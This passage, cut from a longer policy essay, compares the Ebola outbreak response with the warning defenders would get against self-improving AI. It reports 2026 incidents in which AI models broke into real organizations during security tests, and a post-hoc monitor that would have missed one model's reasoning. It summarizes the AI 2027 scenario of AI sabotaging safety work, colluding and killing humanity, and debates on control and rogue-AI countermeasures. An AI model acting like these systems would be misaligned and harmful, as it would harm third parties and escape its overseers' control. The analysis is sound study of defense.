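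Defenders slowed the virus but didn't stop it. If cases had kept doubling every 10 days, as they did early on, the 246 suspected cases of mid-May would have become about 250,000 by day 100. Since late August the DRC has confirmed about 70 new cases a day on average, and the daily number was slightly lower at the end of November than in August. Unless testing has failed to keep up with the epidemic, R is now close to 1. WHO still calls transmission high and sustained, and the international emergency remains in force.

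More than half of the confirmed cases and about 3,400 of the deaths have come since day 100. Had the mission met its target, an authorized vaccine could have prevented some of those deaths, but not all, because vaccinators would have needed weeks or months to reach people. An early alarm could have prevented far more deaths. If the outbreak began in late February and health workers had completed the 7-1-7 steps within 15 days, they would have faced a handful of cases.

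With R near 1, a vaccine could still end the epidemic without reaching most of the population. The Serum Institute has made about 620,000 doses of the Oxford vaccine. If one dose per person is enough and each of the 70 new patients a day has 45 contacts, as in Nigeria, that supply would cover every contact for more than six months.

The trial offers vaccines to the contacts of confirmed patients, so vaccinators can only reach people whom tracers have already found. In recent weeks tracers have followed up 79% to 84% of known contacts, short of the 95% target, and have done worst in North Kivu province, where insecurity is severe. Many patients never appear on a contact list. In August, Janabi said that 60% to 70% of reported deaths were occurring outside treatment centres. If tracers list half of all contacts, vaccinators reach 80% of those, and the vaccine protects 70% of those vaccinated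 in time, vaccination would prevent about 28% of new infections. That would shrink the outbreak if R were 1, but not if it were 1.5.

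## Self-improving AI: how much warning defenders would get

Epidemics usually slow down eventually, but self-improving AI might speed up, because each improvement could help produce the next one sooner. A response that was fast enough in January could then be too slow by June. How much warning defenders get depends on whether progress accelerates this way, and on how long they take to notice, decide and act.

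### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

AI developers improve their models partly by adding chips and partly by writing better software, meaning algorithms and training methods that get more out of the same chips. Suppose AI models did all the software research while the number of chips stayed fixed. If they made the software twice as efficient, the developer could run twice as many copies of them, doubling the number of researchers looking for the next improvement.

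The next improvement would also be harder to find, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. The outcome depends on r, the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort to date doubles. (This r is unrelated to the reproduction number R.) If r is 1, the next doubling of quality takes twice as much work as the last, but twice as many researchers do it, so every doubling takes the same time. If r is above 1, each doubling of total effort more than doubles software quality, and each doubling of quality takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, progress slows even though AI is doing all the research.

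In this simple version, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows how long ten doublings, or about a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took a month.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | about 53 months |
| 1 | the same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6.3 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3.3 months |

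At r = 2 the tenth doubling takes little more than a day, and at r = 0.7 it takes more than a year. So a modest error in estimating r is enough to confuse a process that governments could follow with one that would be over before most of them had met to discuss it.

### Forethought's estimates

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, tried to quantify this for Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. Their model begins when AI can do all AI research. It accounts for an initial jump in speed, for a thousand copies doing less than a thousand times the work of one, and for a limit on how efficient software can become. Their central guess for r was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so they thought accelerating progress was more likely than not but far from certain.

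They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years' worth would. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, when both chips and software were improving, although only software improves in the model.

Davidson and Houlden also estimated that if AI software became a million times better, a company might go from 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top human expert and thinking at 30 times human speed, to 30 million that are far more capable than any person and think at 120 times human speed. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers.

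Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe three loops in a related Forethought paper. AI could improve its own software, design better chips, or help build more chip factories. The last two loops would be slower, but outsiders could see new factories going up. A company that improved only its software would need no new buildings, so the fastest loop would also be the hardest to notice from outside.

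### The evidence from late 2026

AI is already improving itself in a weak form, because AI models now do a growing share of the research at the companies that make them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 measuring the effect at Anthropic. It examined internal performance data, computing budgets and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the results. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

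Both figures are uncertain. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders cannot check much of the conclusion.

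METR's other recent measurement covers models that anyone can use. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time at tasks that take skilled people an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months and now reach up to 27 hours. In January, METR (2026) estimated that they had doubled every 131 days, or about 4.3 months, since 2023. If the new pace held for a year, the longest time horizon would grow about tenfold, to nearly seven working weeks.

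Faster progress doesn't prove that the loop is at work. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, found that three of four measures of capability had sped up. Two straight lines fitted them best, which describes a single change of pace, and Epoch linked that change to the arrival of reasoning models. By contrast, a loop with r above 1 would produce a curve that keeps getting steeper.

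The tests also favour work that a computer can check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations for its own researchers, who judged none of them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts built on METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the forecast task lengths were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Choosing what to research is also hard for a computer to check, so models may speed up other parts of research long before they can do all of it.

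### Chips and slow experiments

The main objection to Forethought's picture is that researchers have to test their ideas, and testing an idea about AI usually means training a model. If the number of chips stays fixed, a million AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting to use them. In the strongest version of this objection, adding researchers makes almost no difference once chips are the limit.

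*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much extra labour the speed-up at Anthropic implies. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the Anthropic study. AI progress comes from both chips and software, and chips had not begun arriving faster, so software would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Software research needs both labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so improving software two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Several months of faster research had also used up some of the easier ideas, which raised Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's employees informally reported about twelve.

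AI has already made researchers several times as productive, and progress has sped up, so the strongest version of the objection is wrong. But if tenfold labour only doubles the pace, each further doubling will take much more labour, and chips could still become the limit later.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reached much the same view, having underestimated how good AI already was at research, and now expects full automation sooner. The finding changed Davidson's view less on whether progress will then keep accelerating, because computing power could plausibly still run short later and some new algorithms may work only in larger models, which need more chips. Even without acceleration, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two or three times as fast, and doubts that society could handle that.

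### What a six-month lag amounts to

Suppose a defender's best AI is six months behind that of the leading developer. At the ordinary pace, the defender lacks six months of progress. If the leader has been moving ten times faster throughout those six months, the defender lacks 60 months of ordinary progress, or five years. The gap is the lag multiplied by the speed-up:

gap in ordinary progress = lag × speed-up

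| Lag behind the leader | Leader at twice the ordinary pace | Leader at ten times the ordinary pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 30 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 60 months |
| 12 months | 24 months | 120 months |

The defender can speed up too, but that doesn't necessarily help. If it follows the same path six months later, it will reach the leader's present level in six months, by which time the leader will have moved on again. The gap also takes time to reach its full size. If the leader became ten times faster only a month ago, the defender is behind by five ordinary months and one fast month, which equals 15 months of progress at the ordinary pace.

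Lags of this size are realistic. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. At the doubled pace METR estimated, a year's lead would equal two years of ordinary progress. The tenfold pace, which would fit ten years of progress into one, is hypothetical.

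The formula for the longest tolerable delay gives a similar result, if time horizons can stand in for the size of the threat. Suppose defenders could cope with systems whose time horizons were up to ten times as long as today's. If time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, defenders would have 12 months to prepare. If growth were ten times as fast, time horizons would double every 11 days and defenders would have 36 days.

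Defenders may not need to match the leader if their systems are hard enough to break into. Whether that is true is central to the dispute over AI 2027, a forecast scenario of self-improving AI. Defenders would still need to know that something has gone wrong.

### Intrusions that went unnoticed for months

In 2026 Anthropic found that its models had broken into real organizations during safety tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, in which a model has to break into a computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them with access.

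On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to start checking its own records on 23 July. It stopped all cybersecurity tests that day and found three incidents the next day. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the earliest dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks. In August, staff gathering records for METR found a set that the first search had missed, which revealed a fourth incident, from January.

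| Model | What it did | Time before Anthropic noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into outside organizations' systems | 6 to 8 months |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | At most 16 weeks |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed | At most 16 weeks |
| Unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company | At most 16 weeks |

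Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so every attack had ended long before anyone looked. Anthropic had the evidence in logs that nobody had reviewed for this purpose, and staff took a day to find it once they searched. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic could reach in July had noticed the intrusion. Only PyPI, the public registry where Mythos 5 had published its package, detected anything quickly. Its automatic checks removed the package in about an hour, but by then the model had obtained a security company's credentials, which it used to enter that company's database.

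These incidents should have been easier to detect than a real loss of control. Anthropic reported in September that each involved a single copy of a model working on its assigned task, and that none of the models tried to hide what it was doing. The July report had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but in September Anthropic judged that the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers showed Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, it classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the attack, it had clearly reached that conclusion in its written reasoning in only about 1% of steps.

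Anthropic then tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Monitors that watch a model live and can block its actions reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed Mythos 5's behaviour, because the reasoning led the monitor, too, to classify everything as simulated. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, partly because they solve more hard problems without visible reasoning.

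Faster research is harder to detect than a break-in because it leaves no victim. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review was published on 5 November, 113 days later. At twice the ordinary pace, research would make more than seven months of progress in that time. That week Anthropic told investors only that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra thought it had already crossed. Well-informed people can disagree about whether a warning threshold has been crossed, as health officials disagreed about the warning signs when they mistook Ebola for cholera.

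### Reporting deadlines

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state once they know of it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours.

Both deadlines are short by government standards, and Anthropic moved at a similar speed in July, telling its victims three days after finding the incidents and the public three days after that. But all the intrusions would have ended before a 72-hour report was due. If AI progress ran at ten times its ordinary pace, a month's worth would happen in 72 hours and five months' worth in 15 days.

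The bigger weakness is that the deadline runs from when the company learns of the incident. Where the delay was already 12 weeks, cutting the limit from 72 hours to one would have saved only about three days. California also counts losing control of a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, so probably none of the four intrusions would have qualified on that ground. And the deadlines cover only reporting to the state, not how soon anyone must act on a report.

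In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed federal rules that would move the decision earlier. Companies would have to assess the risks before they train or start using a powerful new model, and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block training or use that posed an unacceptable risk. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. The evaluators would have seen little of the July problem unless somebody had thought to search the logs, but they could tell outsiders about an acceleration in weeks instead of months. A government that could halt training would be a more central defender than any described so far except the hypothetical guardian, though its power would cover only companies in its own country.

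### Stopping a system that has escaped

If a dangerous model is still running on its developer's computers, the response can be quick. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found suspicious records, without asking anyone. Switching a model off is more dependable than telling it to stop, because it doesn't rely on the model following instructions. In replays of the Mythos 5 attack, a reminder of which systems were off limits stopped the model 90% of the time if it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% of the time after the model had taken three more steps.

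In 2025, Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American policy research organization, examined what to do if that chance had passed. His paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers three last resorts against an AI system that has spread across the world's computers. The first is a nuclear explosion high above the ground, whose electromagnetic pulse can destroy electronics over a wide area. The second is shutting down the internet. The third is software that would either hunt the rogue AI or spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the AI needs.

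Vermeer found that none of these could be relied on and that all of them could do enormous harm. A pulse would also destroy the electronics that hospitals and power grids need. Shutting down the internet runs into the coverage problem again, because it consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks and was designed to keep working when parts of it fail. A rogue AI could survive on any network left running. The third option resembles Welchia, the worm that crippled a Navy network while searching for another worm, and a program capable enough to beat a rogue AI might itself be hard to control.

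Another RAND report that year, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, concentrated on earlier stages. It recommended that governments and companies agree in advance on what counts as losing control, who has to be told and how to contain the system. This is sensible, just as it would have helped to settle a Bundibugyo vaccine trial before the outbreak. But such plans still start only when somebody notices a problem, and plans for switching a system off don't work for open-weight models, which no single party controls.

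### A six-week delay and a two-week wait

Since defenders are slow at every stage, some people want to slow the threat instead. In September, Amodei argued for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), saying that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that safety work needed time to keep up. Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, that a second essay had announced two steps by Anthropic itself.

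Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of the files that contain it. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. This wait directly delays the self-improvement loop, since the newest model can't help build its successor until the time is up.

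The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated what these measures would achieve. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the median results. The estimates in the last two rows assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
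|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous capabilities in general | (same) |
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

A six-week wait gains so little time because Anthropic's staff and models can keep looking for better algorithms during it, and the next training run will benefit from whatever they find. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, and the ranges around all these medians are wide. The estimate for the longest wait also generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model.

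The two or three days measure only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive, and leave out what Anthropic does with the six weeks. If it uses that time to make its files harder to steal, that could help much more than the delay, although outsiders can't easily check how much security improved.

Critics thought the 14-day wait was far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumed for the sake of argument that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and its most dangerous stage. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, but they would gain less time than that because researchers can keep using the previous model during each wait.

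A company that delays voluntarily also gives up some of its lead. A competitor six weeks behind Anthropic in November could catch up by January, and the most advanced model would then belong to a company that had not waited. This is another case of free riding, because each company would rather have the others slow down. Amodei proposes a law that binds all American developers, together with safety talks with China and continued limits on its access to chips. He considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

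Lifland supports the waiting periods but doubts that rules in one country can provide enough time. The AI Futures Project expects that making very capable AI safe will take many years of slower progress, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. The project favors pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the pause to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, it would have the United States resume as slowly as possible without losing its lead.

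## The dispute over AI 2027: many defenders or one leading system

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) had already described in detail what the AI Futures Project hopes a pause would prevent. In its scenario, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research. By September 2027 its newest system, Agent-4, does AI research better than any person. Weaker AIs assigned to watch Agent-4 find signs that it is sabotaging safety work, but a committee of company and government officials votes 6 to 4 to keep using it because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 and wins the American government's trust by being extremely useful. Over the next two years Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart direct a military and industrial build-up in both countries. They then arrange an apparent peace treaty that replaces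 them both with a single new system, Consensus-1. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 spreads a dozen engineered pathogens through major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray once they have infected almost everyone, and sends drones after the survivors.

In a second ending, the committee slows down and people stay in control. The writers considered 2027 the most likely year for AI this capable, though their median estimates were somewhat later. Most critics argued about that date. Buterin instead questioned whether the leading AI could defeat everyone else so easily.

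### Buterin's reply

In *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025), Buterin objected that the scenario's leading AI gains almost unlimited powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they were, even though medicine cures cancer and ageing by 2029 in the same scenario. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit buildings with air filters, germ-killing lamps and sensors by then.

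For airborne diseases, he guessed that better air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, telling people immediately when they are infected by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the airways' immune defenses by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut R by a factor of 18, about enough to stop measles. Laboratories that sequence environmental samples would also make it hard for a pathogen to spread unnoticed.

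These are rough guesses, and they assume the measures reach everyone. If a measure reaches only a share c of transmission and cuts it f-fold there, overall transmission falls to 1 − c + c/f of its original level. The table applies this formula to all three measures, assuming each reaches the same share at random.

| Share of transmission each measure reaches | Combined reduction in R |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9-fold |
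| 80% | 7.3-fold |
| 95% | 14-fold |
| 100% | 18-fold |

At half coverage, the three measures together would narrowly fail to stop a virus with R = 3. Buterin's plan therefore depends on near-universal installation, which has been the slowest stage in most of the cases so far.

Buterin made a similar argument about software. An attacker with a superhuman bug-finder would have the advantage at first, but in the long run developers would run the same tools and remove the flaws before release. The flood of flaw reports in 2026 fits his account of the early period. His long-run argument applies to new code, and owners would still have to replace the old code on their machines. He also wants people to have their own AI that warns them when another AI is trying to mislead them. If time is short, he would start with politicians, civil servants and others who make important decisions.

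He said the defense could succeed only if local authorities rather than one system ran physical security, the attacker could not hack every country's defenses at once, and it did not control information so completely that nobody tried to defend themselves. He also conceded that a biological war waged by AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people did, and that his biological defenses would not stop insect-sized killer drones. But he thought an AI that already held a strong position might not attack if the attack had a high chance of even partly failing.

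Buterin said he preferred armoring the sheep to hunting down all the wolves. Hutchins's case for hardening company networks is similar, but Buterin added a political reason. He argued that a central system for hunting attackers is itself a target, and that an AI that captured it could turn it against the people it protected. He has kept this view, and *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that keep people safe without taking away their freedom.

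### The 2042 pandemic and the computing pause

Six months before his reply, Buterin had sketched a well-defended world in *d/acc*. In his scenario, it is 2042 and a new virus may have reached your city. Laboratories sequenced its genome yesterday, and a software update already lets people's pocket air testers detect it. Instructions for a vaccine that any modern medical facility can make will follow within weeks. Most people do nothing and rely on the filters in their buildings. Two months later the outbreak is over, because 60% of people wore a mask when their tester beeped and stayed home when they tested positive.

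If those 60% stopped passing the virus on altogether, R would fall to 40% of its previous value, so the filters must already have brought it below 2.5 for the outbreak to shrink. Only the software update and the vaccine have to be fast in this scenario, because people had 17 years to install everything else, and the vaccine does not matter much.

Buterin thought the best criticism of his programme was that the world may not have 17 years. AI safety researchers had told him that superhuman AI might be about six years away, so he considered which rules he would support if it came that soon. His first choice was legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe. Owners would then have to pay for harm to strangers, which would address the free riding that leaves so many servers unpatched.

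If liability was not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one to two years at a critical moment. Manufacturers would build a lock into industrial AI hardware, but not consumer devices. The hardware would run only if it received signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The same signatures would unlock every machine, so nobody could exempt a country or an army from a shutdown.

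Because all three bodies have to sign, any one of them could refuse without negotiating with the other two, and the machines would halt within a week. This decision would be unusually fast for an international measure, but a single mistaken or captured body could also shut down most of the world's AI.

Installing the locks would take much longer. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and all new hardware had the lock, locked hardware would provide 90% of that power after a little over three years and 99% after nearly seven. Buterin regards liability and the pause as stopgaps, since he expects that in five years a laptop will be able to do what takes a supercomputer today. The pause would give people time to put the defenses in place.

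### Six months behind, or three

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong with comments, and other researchers joined the discussion. He agreed with much of the essay. He wrote that there would be more room for defenses if superhuman AI arrived later, and that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in the scenario. He even accepted that a rival company with a trustworthy AI could prepare quickly enough against any particular attack, such as a bioweapon.

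Kokotajlo doubted that there would be such a rival. He thought a six-month lead was probably too big, because the stronger AI could find a strategy the defenders had missed or sabotage their preparations. By the earlier calculation, six months can amount to five years of ordinary progress. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. But at least one of them would still need a trustworthy AI, and he expected that making it trustworthy would delay that company by more than three months.

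Tom Davidson, who worked on the Forethought estimates, replied that a six-month delay seems fine because rolling out physical infrastructure takes years, and so does an AI takeover.

The two positions can be compared with a simple inequality. Let L be how far the defenders' best AI lags behind the leader, D the time they need to put defenses in place, and A the time the attacker needs before nobody can stop it. Defense succeeds if

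L + D < A

*AI 2027* offers two candidates for A. The biological attack comes in mid-2030, but *AI 2027* judges that December 2027 was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of keeping control. The table counts from September 2027, when Agent-4 appears, and assumes that the defenders reach Agent-4's level L months later and start work at once.

| Deadline | A | Time left for D if L is 3 months | Time left for D if L is 6 months |
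|---|---|---|---|
| People lose political control (December 2027) | about 3 months | none | none |
| Biological attack (mid-2030) | about 33 months | about 30 months | about 27 months |

Davidson's argument works for the second row, where a three-month difference hardly matters. Kokotajlo is worried about the first row. He imagines that the leading company spends 2028 buying, merging with or squeezing out its competitors, so that nobody is left to build the defenses. A rival three months behind would catch up just as the chance to build them disappeared.

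Defenders also may not get the full 33 months. Consensus-1 waits that long to be certain of winning, but an attacker that saw filters going up everywhere might strike earlier. Releasing a pathogen also takes far less equipment than protecting every building against it, so Davidson's point is weaker if the attacker needs only a laboratory to win than if it needs an army of robots.

There is some evidence about L. The short gaps that Amodei described between the leading American companies are near Kokotajlo's more hopeful case, and the companies have not merged. But these are present gaps, and they could widen if progress accelerates. Buterin himself explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, that the ratio between AIs stays the same if they all grow exponentially, but even a small lead turns into a larger and larger ratio if growth is faster than exponential.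 For example, a developer three months ahead has AI about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's if capability doubles every six months, but eight times as capable if it doubles every month.

There is less evidence on how much making AI trustworthy slows a developer down. Anthropic's six-week training delay would use up half of a three-month lead if its competitors did not also wait, though the time lost may be much smaller because its research continues in the meantime. The delay is also weak evidence of how long it would take to make a superhuman system safe, which nobody has done.

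D is easier to measure, at least for existing technology. Judging by the records for browser updates, patches and COVID-19 vaccines, three months would be enough for some software but almost nothing physical. Buterin would answer that AI-run factories and robots will be much faster, which is plausible but untested.

Defenders could also start before the dangerous AI exists, which would make D matter less. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that superhuman AI could be catastrophic, doubted that they would. Chatbots had encouraged people's delusions, and he asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of them before they became a problem. The example is small, but vaccine funding also tends to arrive after an outbreak.

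The time available may also be shrinking. In 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that it had moved its forecasts earlier after watching the evidence for three months. Kokotajlo's previous median date for an AI that can automate coding was late 2029. Buterin had said that his arguments become stronger the longer superhuman AI takes to arrive, so this revision counts against them.

Even defenses that are finished in time may not be enough. In Kokotajlo's example, if France's power grid and networks resisted superhuman hacking, Consensus-1 could not win with a single attack, but France would still have to beat an army of drones and robots built in the United States and China. He compared Buterin's approach to dealing with murder by giving everyone body armor. He said that would be better than relying on police, but it isn't feasible, so societies go after murderers.

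### Who would build the defenses

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, raised a different problem. In the scenario, the defensive technology would come from AI, and the best AIs all belong to the coalition that wants to take over. They could fail to produce whatever would stop them, or produce a poor version. Having more companies might not help, because even hundreds or thousands of them would train their systems with similar methods on similar data.

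This is the problem of observers who all use the same test, applied to the defenders themselves. Some early evidence supports this concern. The break-ins during safety tests in 2026 involved models from two competing companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither company's models were plotting, so the incidents show that separately trained systems can share a weakness, but not that they would share a goal.

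Davidson thought people could catch an AI that held back. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defenses and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, that would be suspicious, and the company could train the AI not to leave out such ideas. Kokotajlo replied that the evidence would never be clear enough. Outside experts could easily list ten reforms that would make OpenAI's governance safer, he argued, and the company would probably be carrying out few of them. Nobody concludes that the company is evil, because reasonable people disagree about priorities. Similarly, an AI could fund many impressive defensive projects and neglect only the ones that threatened its plans.

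Lukas Finnveden, another AI researcher, pointed out that the analogy depends on who applies the pressure. A few nonprofits could not change OpenAI much, but the US government and most of civil society together could. Kokotajlo accepted that things would go differently if OpenBrain's whole staff wanted the defenses and distrusted its AI, but in his scenario the leadership trusts it. Davidson's test is therefore more useful before such trust develops, and a company could run it now, while human experts can still judge the answers.

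### Whether misaligned systems would cooperate

Finnveden expected that if several companies stayed close together but none of their AIs was trustworthy, the AIs would cooperate to overthrow humanity and then divide the spoils. *AI 2027* describes one way AIs could cooperate without trusting each other. Two rival countries' AIs design a joint successor that is bound to their agreement, and both countries gradually replace their old systems with it. If one side cheats when 30% of its machines have switched, it has to fight that 30% as well as its rival.

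Davidson asked why the AIs would make deals with each other rather than with people. Any one of them could expose the rest. Humans can back an offer with courts and contracts, whereas AIs planning an illegal coup have good reason to doubt each other's promises. Revolutionaries often turn on each other for the same reason.

The number of systems matters here only if they decide independently. If each of five AIs has a 20% chance of informing on the others, the chance that at least one does is 67%. If their training is so similar that they all decide the same way, the chance is still 20%. So Demski's worry about similar training weakens Davidson's case too.

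Others doubted that the deals would work. Thane Ruthenis argued that people cannot enforce a bargain with a superintelligent AI or check that it is keeping its side, so it would betray them once it no longer needed them. Finnveden favored offering deals but thought it less than 50% likely that humans would credibly offer a large share of future resources, even if doing so would prevent a takeover. Davidson replied that a few people could make an offer without all of humanity agreeing, and that an AI with modest wants might accept a small offer. Nobody has tested these claims on systems capable of a takeover.

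### The case for a single guardian

One powerful defender looks more attractive if many defenders may be too slow, too similar or too easy to set against each other. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposed one in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, well before today's language models. It would be moderately smarter than people, with access to surveillance systems all over the world and control of a huge number of robots. Its built-in goals would include preventing anyone from developing technology that threatened its mission. It would avoid changing its own goals, quickly raising its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose. After at most 200 years, it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI that people had worked out how to build safely.

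Goertzel argued mainly that people cannot realistically stop technology from advancing, that each advance lets smaller groups do more damage with less skill and money, and that governments are too slow to keep up. He also thought a limited guardian would be much easier to build than an AI that stays friendly while making itself vastly more intelligent. He disliked the idea of a guardian but compared it to government, which he also considered unpleasant but necessary.

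Such a guardian would shorten every stage of the response. It would detect a threat without waiting for a report, decide without a meeting, and act through machines already in place. It also would not have to persuade anyone, so a reluctant country could not hold up the response, a delay Bostrom feared. In the most extreme form of surveillance he described, everyone would wear a device that sends video and audio to computers that check for dangerous activity.

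Air filters don't stop drones, but a guardian could in principle respond to an entirely new threat. That advantage matters if an attacker can take over by winning in a single area, such as biology or hacking. In that case, *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues, success in all the other areas does not save the defenders. The essay also describes how the law limits defenders. A company's defensive AI may act only on its clients' systems, and a police AI may act only after a crime and within its own country, while a hostile AI can ignore these limits. A guardian with worldwide authority would face no gaps between jurisdictions.

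### The case against it

A guardian can't protect anyone until it is built, which Goertzel guessed in 2011 would take a couple of decades. It also needs cameras, robots and network access nearly everywhere, so it would have the same coverage problem as Buterin's filters and probably meet more resistance. Goertzel accepted that either one party would have to impose it without asking everybody else, or powerful governments would have to cooperate far more than they do today. To impose it, one party would have to win the race to powerful AI, and competitors who expected someone to win would have a strong reason to go faster.

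The guardian must also have the right goals. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that making one safe would require solving most or all of the problems involved in building any safe superhuman AI. If so, people would first have to solve the problem that the guardian was meant to give them time to solve. Goertzel answered that an AI lacks people's inborn tendency to grow selfish with power and would keep the goals its designers gave it. But he admitted that nobody can specify those goals precisely. He proposed instructing the AI to stay open to the possibility that it had misunderstood them, and conceded that it might misunderstand that instruction too.

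Another danger is that a mistake could be permanent. Goertzel wanted a 200-year limit, but the abstract of his later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also allows for a guardian that holds back more advanced AI forever. A system strong enough to stop every rival could stop anyone from correcting it. *AI 2027* shows how that could happen. Consensus-1 has the reach of a guardian and the trust of both governments, and people discover its real goals only when it attacks. Buterin concluded that building one dominant AI could make the world less safe, because it removes the means to respond if that AI turns out to be misaligned.

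Whether one guardian is riskier than many defenders depends on how the defenses combine. Suppose a guardian has a 10% chance of failing, and ten independent defenders each have a 30% chance. If one working defender is enough to stop the threat, the ten together fail about six times in a million, and the guardian is far more dangerous. If all ten must work because a threat that gets past one reaches everyone, they succeed less than 3% of the time, and the guardian is much better. Armor moves the world towards the first case, because a region that protects itself can survive even if its neighbors do not. The second case applies when a pathogen or AI grows strong in one undefended region and then overwhelms the others.

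### International control of AI development

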